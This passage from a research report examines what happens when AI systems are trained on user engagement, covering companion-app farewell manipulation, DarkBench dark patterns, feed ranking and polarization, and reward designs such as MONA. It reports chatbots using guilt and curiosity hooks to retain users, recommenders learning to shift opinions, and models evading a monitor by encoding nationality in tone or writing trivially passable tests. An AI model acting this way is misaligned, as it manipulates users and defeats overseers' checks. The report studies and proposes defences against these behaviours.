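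To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or a line taken from the apps, and they could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

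| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages sent after the reply | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Pleading, as if leaving would hurt the character | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
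| Grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic the researchers tested kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The hook that promised one more thing worked best by far. People rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it did not significantly increase their intention to leave the app, criticize it or hold the company liable. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

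People stayed because the hook made them curious or, in some cases, because the harsher lines made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. A reward based on the number of messages would increase even when the message was "I really have to go."

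The comparison probably exaggerates what manipulation adds, because the polite farewell closed the conversation while the hook invited an answer. A friendly question about tomorrow's plans might also have kept people talking. The effect is also smaller when averaged across a whole service, since only some conversations include a goodbye. If 11.5% to 23.2% do, the hook would add about 0.4 to 0.8 messages to the average conversation.

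In a later talk on this research, also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reported that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less drawn in by curiosity. That gives users some protection, but it also means that selecting for longer conversations would favor hooks that people don't recognize as manipulative.

### Dark patterns in general-purpose models

Kran and colleagues looked for similar behavior in ordinary language models. Their test, DarkBench, has 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of behavior, and three AI models judge the replies. Across 14 models, the judges found such behavior in 48% of conversations on average, with rates from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

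| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially a misleading one | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favoring its developer's products | 29% |
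| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views with even slight dishonesty | 13% |

The prompts were meant to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% does not estimate how often users meet them. The categories are also very broad. A summary can change a text's meaning because the model made a mistake, and a model that writes harmful content on request is doing what the user asked rather than steering them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

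DarkBench grades text and does not measure its effect on people. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people neutral and manipulative replies across 12 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, their vulnerability index averaged 0.22 for neutral replies and 0.58 for replies that invoked authority, the most effective tactic. But the index combines compliance with trust and emotional reactions, so it doesn't show how many more people did what the model suggested. Their measure of how long the effects lasted is also hard to interpret, because after a week it was 0.61 for appeals to authority but also 0.32 for neutral replies, which contained no manipulation.

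### Whether training produced the tactics

These experiments show that such tactics can change what people do, but not that training on behavior taught any chatbot to use them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the clingy farewells came from optimization, developers' prompts or a side effect of fine-tuning. They see the absence of these tactics in Flourish as a sign that a company's aims matter, but Flourish may differ from the other apps in many other ways.

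Chai appears to be the only one of the six apps with a detailed public account of training on engagement, and its rate was the lowest of the five that used these tactics. That account dates from 2023, and Chai may have changed its methods since.

The mix of tactics doesn't look like the result of selection for longer conversations either. The two most common tactics were the least effective at keeping people talking, and the most effective was the fourth most common. Selection for retention wouldn't explain the mix any better, because pleading, the second most common tactic, made people much more inclined to quit the app. However, the researchers tested only one wording of each tactic, on their own chatbot, and the results might differ in the actual apps.

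The models may instead have learned to be clingy from fiction and role-play in their training text. Mistral 7B fostered friendship in 93% of DarkBench's retention conversations, although its developer gains little from longer chats because anyone can run the model without paying. On Character.ai, users also write the characters, and De Freitas and colleagues picked popular ones from those on screen. If possessive characters attract more users and the app then shows them to more people, the app may have selected for possessiveness by optimizing on user behavior, without any training of the model.

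A company could investigate where the habit came from by sending its model the same goodbyes before and after training it on engagement. Rewarding continued conversation would probably strengthen the habit, whatever its origin.

### Attachment to chatbots

Keeping someone in an app for another minute is a much smaller effect than making them want or need it. Psychologists disagree about whether chatbots create that want or need. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

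The review uses strict definitions. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world and suffers when separated from it. Addiction requires something like losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities or continuing despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough. The review, which does not claim to be exhaustive, found insufficient evidence of attachment or addiction, but this does not show that they don't occur.

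Someone's reliance on a chatbot can also be worrying without meeting those definitions. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Most of the 18 had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal subjects. Some worried about becoming dependent but carried on, often because therapy cost too much or they did not want to burden friends. The paper asserts that the chatbots are optimized for engagement but does not examine how developers trained them. The interviews suggest another reason to be cautious about rewarding return visits, since a person may come back because she lacks other support.

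De Freitas, by contrast, argues that attachment theory is the right framework for relationships with AI companions, according to a summary by Harvard's HBS AI Institute. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. They also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology.

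*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two chatbot updates. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the share on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

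This is evidence of distress at separation, one of the four signs of attachment, but it doesn't establish the other three. People who post on these forums are also likely to be unusually heavy users, and the researchers classified their words without assessing anyone clinically. De Freitas worries that attachment leaves users exposed to whatever the company does next, though he doesn't regard it as harmful in itself.

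The GPT-5 case also shows how hard it can be to undo such a bond once a product has encouraged it. The update reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic, and many users had liked the old warmth. Training on those users' ratings, or on how much they used the product afterwards, could easily have brought the flattery back.

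## What recommender systems show about optimizing for engagement

Social media companies optimized for engagement years before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Twitter, now called X, began ranking its feed by algorithm in 2016. Such a system predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways to each post it could show. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm used ten of these predictions in April 2023, including whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

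A typical feed scores each post by multiplying the predicted probability of each kind of reaction by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.34, so it appears higher in the feed, even if most of the replies are complaints.

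Social media feeds are the longest-running large-scale example of optimizing an AI system for what people do. Models fitted to users' past behavior predict how they will respond to each post, and the platform shows the highest-scoring posts, much as Chai sent the highest-scoring of four drafts. Platforms also A/B test versions of the ranking algorithm to find those that keep users coming back.

Critics claim that feeds optimized for engagement show people things they don't endorse, that the feeds change people's attitudes or mood, and that the algorithms learn to change people because doing so increases engagement. Each claim needs its own evidence. A user may regret much of what she reads without changing her opinions, and a feed may change her opinions even if its algorithm hasn't learned to change them.

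### What people say they want to see

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that 806 American users would have seen in Twitter's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants then judged all the tweets in random order. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

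| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement ranking doesn't generally show people things they would rather not see, but politics was the exception. The ranked feed's political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Users wanted fewer tweets like these. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so a company that measured only usage would have missed the problem.

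Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, since a pleasant feed should bring people back. Readers felt happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten or so tweets that the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side hardly changed. Ranking tweets this way could therefore show people more of what they already believe. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. When they broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the new feed contained much less hostility toward the other side without favoring the user's own side.

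Studies that let people express their preferences in other ways have found an even wider gap. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that feeds based on young adults' stated preferences had less in common with an engagement-maximizing feed than randomly ordered feeds did. The stated-preference feeds showed people opposing views about as often as the engagement feed did, which suggests that ranking by stated preferences need not create an echo chamber.

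None of this shows which preferences a platform should follow. People filling in a survey may describe the readers they would like to be, and they might find a feed based on those answers dull.

### Why longer use can leave people worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a reason to distrust behavior as evidence of what users want. It compares the user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

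Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one, called system 1, moves on to the next item whenever the current one hooks it. The reflective one, system 2, decides whether to visit the platform, but it can end a visit only when system 1 isn't hooked. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

Let v be the average value of an item to system 2, and W the value of whatever the user could have done instead. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q, and system 1 is hooked with probability p. On average, a visit then has these results:

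items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items she goes on viewing after she has had enough. With v at 1.5 and W at 1, the model gives these figures:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
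| Interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A company that records only how many items a user consumes can't tell content that stays interesting from content that is hard to put down, since both raise the number from 10 to 15. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, use grows until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only p can change, the value of p that maximizes use leaves the user with no net benefit.

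Compelling content can also be good. Suppose every increase in p raises v by the same amount. The value to the user then rises from 5 to about 9.7 as visits lengthen from 10 items to 12, but falls to zero by the time they reach 24. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only until visits reach about 12 items.

In the model, the company wants only to make users happy, but it does harm because it takes what they do as evidence of what they want. The researchers chose to count the preferences users have on reflection, without assuming that reflection is always right in practice.

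In this model, return visits are more informative than session length because the reflective system 2 decides whether to come back. This fits Chai's results, in which the reward with the largest increase in conversation length had the smallest increase in retention. But the user keeps returning as long as a visit isn't worse than staying away, so retention wouldn't show the harm until the platform had eliminated all the value she once got from it.

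Users can try to retrain a feed by ignoring what they don't want, but this takes discipline. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works, on a service that earns more the longer she listens. If she would listen to another kind of music for three times as long once it starts, then in the simplest version of the model she has to reduce the probability that she plays it to below a third before calm music becomes the better choice for the service. Retraining the feed is even harder when other users with the opposite interests have shaped what the service plays by default.

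### Whether feeds change attitudes and mood

Researchers can test a feed's effect on people by changing what randomly chosen users see. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra et al., 2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler et al., 2026) switched the ranking off for some X users and on for others. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2025) kept X's ranked feed but changed how many hostile political posts people saw. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X.

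All four measured affective polarization, which means disliking people in the other political party. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel toward each party from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Affective polarization | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological instead of ranked | Up to three months | No detectable effect | Much less time spent |
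| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off | About seven weeks | No significant effect | Higher engagement when switched on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | One week | Warmth toward the other party +2.1 or −2.5 points | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to six months | Gap in warmth between the parties −1.5 points | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 minutes a day |

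The results differ partly because a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes may have offset each other. Meta also made dozens of emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed around the election, so the comparison group may not have seen the usual ranking.

Narrower changes on Meta's platforms had no detectable effect on attitudes either. One experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that these users saw much less political news and clicked less, but their beliefs did not measurably change. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment that cut exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation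 by about 70%, also without measurable effects. The average user had seen little from such sources to begin with.

The experiment on X suggests another explanation, that switching a feed off may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 users to a ranked or chronological feed in the summer of 2023. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. They also became 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties did not change.

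People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in political views. The estimate for all political attitudes combined is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift. The most likely reason is that these people kept following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed. Seven weeks of the ranked feed led former users of the chronological feed to follow more conservative activists. In the chronological feeds these users would now see, conservative accounts supplied 9 percentage points more of the posts.

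This makes the Meta results less reassuring, because nearly everyone in those experiments had already spent years with a ranked feed. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and may respond differently to a change. It's also unclear whether engagement ranking caused the shift. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts and far fewer from news organizations, and Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

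Piccardi and colleagues changed the content directly. They used a language model to flag political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of what the 1,256 participants saw. The figures in the table come from the study's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Most participants did not notice that the researchers' browser extension had affected their experience, so their answers are less likely to reflect what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

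The experiment shows that hostile posts can change how people feel about the other party. It is less clear that engagement ranking is why people see those posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A feed could therefore increase hostility simply by promoting political posts. However, Milli and colleagues found that the political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed were unusually angry, so Twitter's predictions may have reflected a difference that this comparison missed.

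Stray and colleagues tested milder changes for longer, with 9,386 participants. One version moved compassionate or thoughtful posts up the feed, and another also moved insulting or outraged posts down. Others added news from ideologically varied sources, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or appealed to both parties. Averaged over all five versions, the gap in warmth narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this to about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization, though it is a small change for any one person. They found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

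Rewarding either user ratings or time spent would not reliably have favored the less polarizing feeds. The version that added news reduced polarization about as much as any other, but users reported worse experiences with it, so a reward based on their ratings would have counted against it. Most of the versions reduced time spent on Facebook, but most increased it on X, so a reward based on time spent would have favored most of them only on X. The increase on X also shows that a platform's existing feed does not necessarily maximize use, even if the company wants it to.

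Effects on mood seem to pass quickly. In the experiment on hostile posts, people who saw fewer of them reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale while using the feed, and people who saw more reported similar increases. By the end of the study, the researchers found no difference in the emotions people associated with using social media. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on well-being after seven weeks.

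*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of the reward itself. In a controlled experiment, combining personalization with a reward for engagement increased polarization and led people to consume more ideologically extreme content. This supports the idea that the reward matters, but a controlled setting leaves out much of what shapes opinions on a real platform.

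The field experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, journalists, politicians and ordinary users would learn which posts now did well and write more of them. Milli and colleagues point out that years of engagement ranking may already have made chronological feeds angrier in this way. If so, comparing chronological feeds with engagement-ranked ones would understate the ranking's effect.

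### Whether systems learn to change people

A recommender system can cause a lasting change in users' opinions without having learned to do so. For example, a feed that promotes popular posts may draw people toward certain activists as a side effect. The stronger claim is that a system chooses recommendations because they will make users easier to engage later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behavior user tampering.

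The clearest demonstrations are simulations. In the one described earlier, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender that learned to make partisan users more partisan by showing them articles from the other side. It used the same strategy on simulated users who were not in its training, including some with more extreme views.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned strategy with a simple rule that picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had earned the most clicks per article. The rule earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the harmful strategy when a far less harmful one was nearly as good. But it also means that giving up the harmful strategy would have reduced rewards only slightly. With noisy data from real users, a learner might never detect so small an advantage.

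Field evidence is mixed on whether articles from the other political side make people more partisan, as the simulation assumes. Stray and colleagues reduced polarization slightly by adding news from across the political spectrum, and they cite an experiment in which people who subscribed to news outlets they disagreed with became slightly less polarized. If real users respond that way, the strategy would fail, though a recommender might find another way to make them more predictable.

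Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, considers a different danger, that a designer might deliberately use a recommender to change people's opinions. This danger doesn't depend on the system discovering manipulation by itself. Sparr gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation, including one meant to polarize users and one meant to depolarize them. He says his work isn't meant to prove that anyone is manipulating users this way now, or that current technology would allow it.

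None of these studies shows that a deployed recommender has learned user tampering. The conditions for it may exist, since Kasirzadeh and Evans report that platforms such as Facebook have begun using reinforcement learning for recommendations. The closest evidence from a real platform is the experiment on X, where the ranked feed increased engagement and changed whom people followed. But posts in the ranked feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. An algorithm that promoted popular posts could have produced both effects without accounting for how users would change.

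A company could test for user tampering by training one recommender on immediate clicks and another on engagement over several weeks, then comparing them. Tampering would show up as recommendations that lose clicks at first but gain more later by changing what people like. Recommenders also show people unlikely items to find out what they already like, so the company would still have to rule out that explanation.

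## Safeguards built into the reward and the training

To train on behavior without teaching a model to change people, developers can alter what earns the reward or how training assigns credit for it. Most of these methods come from work on recommender systems and small simulated worlds, and researchers have tried only some of them on language models.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers train a separate model of what the user likes and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. In the earlier example, a political post got more clicks than a gardening post only because it made the user angry. With a model of the calm user, the reward is 0.2 for the political post and 0.3 for the gardening post, so making her angry no longer increases the reward. The recommender still has a reason to find posts she likes,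 because the model predicts clicks on them.

Everitt and colleagues warn that the protection works only if the predictions describe the original user, without the effects of posts she has read since. One way to get such predictions is to estimate how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it alone. This removes the influence of earlier posts but not of the post itself. If the political headline angers her at a glance and she clicks, the model will learn an angry user's click rate even from records of posts offered alone.

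A model fitted to past behavior also fails to filter out deception that works immediately. Past shoppers believed the false stock notice and bought, so the model predicts that the next shopper will too. The ad-writing models at Meta and Baidu, which were trained against fixed predictors of this kind, had the same weakness.

A fixed model also goes out of date because people's tastes change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, so developers have to refit the model periodically. If they refit it on recent clicks, they build the recommender's past influence into the new model.

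### Counting only some of the effects

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of a system's surroundings, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. The system may still affect the delicate part, but any reward that results from that effect doesn't count toward its objective.

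Let a be the system's action, a₀ a default action, Z the user's opinions and U the reward. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest

E[U(a, Z as it would be after a)]

A path-specific objective looks for the action with the highest

E[U(a, Z as it would be after a₀)]

The action can still raise the reward in every other way. Predicting clicks from a fixed model of the user is the special case in which her opinions stay the same.

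Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but someone is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches it to do so. If the reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers want, because the agent adapts to events it had no reason to cause. Similarly, a recommender that radicalizes a user by accident will go on showing them posts that suit a radical.

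They also tried the method on the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate but letting the system increase their loyalty. Over 100 runs, interests drifted less than with ordinary population-based training. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer.

Some drift remained, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them a little, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed them the same topics more often. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. If the posts a user finds most interesting also radicalize her, a system that shows her those posts will radicalize her even without an incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues suggest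 that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

To apply the method, developers have to know which variables are delicate, how the system's actions affect them, and how they would have developed under the default. Experiments alone can't show the last of these beyond a single step, because nobody can observe a user who has seen a month of posts but holds the opinions of someone who hasn't. Developers therefore need a simulator or extra assumptions. They can simulate a default system they trust, assume a rule for how opinions normally drift, or treat opinions as fixed at their current value. All three reduced drift by similar amounts in the news simulation, though the first did slightly better.

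It is hard to decide which effects to exclude in a sales conversation, because an assistant affects purchases almost entirely through what the customer believes. If its developers treat her beliefs as delicate, the assistant gets no reward for the false stock notice, but it also gets none for a correct answer about battery life. If they don't, it gets as much reward for the lie as before. They would have to exclude only the effects of false beliefs, which requires a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane and Ward (2023) tested an algorithm that removes the paths that reward deception, but they used two simple games whose causal structure they had designed. Nobody has a comparable causal diagram of an open-ended conversation.

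### Penalizing changes in preferences

A penalty can discourage even changes that the system has no incentive to cause, because it applies regardless of the cause. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it, and training it to keep those changes close to ones the designers consider safe.

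The researchers start by fitting a model to records of what past users saw and chose. Given a user's history, the model estimates her current preferences and predicts her next choice. Running the model forward with a different recommender simulates how her preferences would change. Because the records contain choices but not preferences, the researchers have to assume a rule connecting the two.

They then value each item the user chooses by three sets of preferences: those she has at that moment, those she started with, and those she would have developed with a random feed. Suppose a video that stokes outrage is worth 0.9 by her current preferences, which the recommender has shaped, 0.1 by her initial preferences, and 0.2 by the preferences she would have developed with a random feed, for a total of 1.2. A cooking video worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 totals 1.7, so the recommender earns a higher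 score by showing the cooking video, even though she now prefers the outrage video.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew:

| Recommender trained for | Value by current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
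| Immediate sum of all three | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term sum of all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement achieved the most of it by shifting people toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. Penalizing these shifts reduced long-term engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few companies would agree. The large rise in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalized recommenders were trained on that sum.

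In practice a company would have to train and evaluate the recommender with its fitted model of users, because it can't observe their true preferences. Carroll and colleagues also tested this setup. The penalized recommender reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for one trained only on long-term engagement, so the method worked despite the errors in the fitted model. But the fitted model estimated the latter's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value. It ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly understated the harm from the one trained only on engagement.

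These results come from a simulation built so that changing users' preferences would be rewarded. The simulated users were designed to behave more predictably in two regions of preference, which made them easier to engage once they were there. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and capturing those would take much more varied data.

Choosing the baseline is the hardest part. Using someone's initial preferences leads to the lock-in described earlier. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences a person would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can observe those preferences, so a random feed is used as a substitute, but it influences people too. In the simulation, it moved users in the opposite direction from the engagement-trained recommenders, so the two baselines implied different end points for users. On a real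 platform, a random feed would also reflect whatever people upload most.

The researchers describe adding the measures together as hedging their bets. This is reasonable because every known objective for changing preferences has flaws, but the penalty still applies to welcome changes. For example, a service would lose reward for introducing the streaming customer to documentaries she came to love.

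### Short horizons with an overseer's foresight

Instead of estimating how people will change, developers can prevent later rewards from influencing earlier decisions. The name *MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training scores each step by

immediate reward + approval

and ignores everything the step leads to later. Approval is an overseer's judgment, made in advance, of how useful the step will be. The model can therefore learn to carry out long plans, but training favors only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

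A streaming service's assistant trained this way could learn to mention a cheaper plan, because an overseer would expect that to help the customer. It would gain nothing by spending months building her taste for cliffhangers, because her later payments would never count toward the reward for the earlier recommendations.

*MONA* includes tests of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks of two steps each. In one, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject it. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more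 harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

In the other task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. MONA produced a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could reinforce the first.

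The third test was a small grid world in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. According to the published figures cited in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a neural network given ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while one trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Those results relied on a perfect overseer, which Heath replaced with models that had learned to predict good and bad behavior from examples. The best of the resulting agents never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might have helped. It is not yet known whether the agent would still avoid cheating as it became more capable.

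For behavior-based rewards, the main limitation is that MONA doesn't prevent a model from misbehaving within a single step, and the paper gives sycophancy as an example. An assistant still has an incentive to lie in a single reply, because it earns full reward if the overseer believes the lie. MONA also doesn't remove habits the model picked up before this training. The method is meant for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. The paper advises against using it on current systems because it also rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognize, and recommends better monitoring for those systems instead.

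The approval also has to be based on what the overseer expects to happen rather than on what happens. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based approval on the result. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone because the tone influenced the frozen copy's decision.

MONA therefore conflicts with the hindsight ratings described earlier, which do depend on outcomes. The paper argues that judging in advance will be safer for very capable systems. Whether it is safer depends largely on how good the outcome measure is. In the loan task, the measure rewarded exactly what the designers wanted to prevent. A much better measure is whether a television has the resolution a customer needs, because a model that finds a clever way to get her a suitable television has not harmed her. Retention is more like the loan task, because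 a company can keep a customer by serving her well or by making it hard for her to leave.

### Thresholds instead of weighted sums

Most of the commercial systems described earlier that limit a behavioral reward do so by adding other scores to it. A sum allows a large enough gain on one score to pay for a loss on another. Suppose a model can write three ads for the same product, with these invented scores:

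| Ad | Honesty (0–1) | Clicks per 100 views | Clicks + 5 × honesty | Clicks + 10 × honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 3.0 | 7.75 | 12.5 |
| Exaggerated | 0.80 | 3.6 | 7.60 | 11.6 |
| False | 0.40 | 6.0 | 8.00 | 10.0 |

With a weight of 5 on honesty, the false ad scores higher than the accurate one. Doubling the weight puts the accurate ad ahead, but only until the model finds a false ad that gets 9 clicks, which scores 13. Whatever the weight, enough clicks will outweigh the dishonesty, and training pushes the model to find ads that get more clicks.

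Now suppose that clicks count toward the reward only if an ad scores at least 0.9 for honesty. The false ad gets no reward, whether it gets 6 clicks or 60. The exaggerated ad gets no reward either, so the company gives up some sales that it might have considered harmless.

Han and colleagues suggested a rule like this after Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" for hearts. They would reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores. They expected the helpfulness model to accept a goodbye from a chatbot whose user is leaving but not a goodbye at every turn. They left the test to future work, but their published figures give some idea of what a threshold might have done:

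| Version | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
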